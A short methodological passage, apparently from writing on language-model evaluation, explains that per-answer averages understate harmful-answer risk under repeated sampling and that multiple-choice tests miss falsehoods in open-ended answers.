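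An average over single answers can miss a risk that grows with the number of samples. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Greater variety could raise that chance without changing the average, by spreading harmful answers over more requests, just as it raises the chance of solving a hard problem at least once. Similarly, multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge measure whether a model can still pick out the right answer, but not how many of its more unusual answers to an open question are false.
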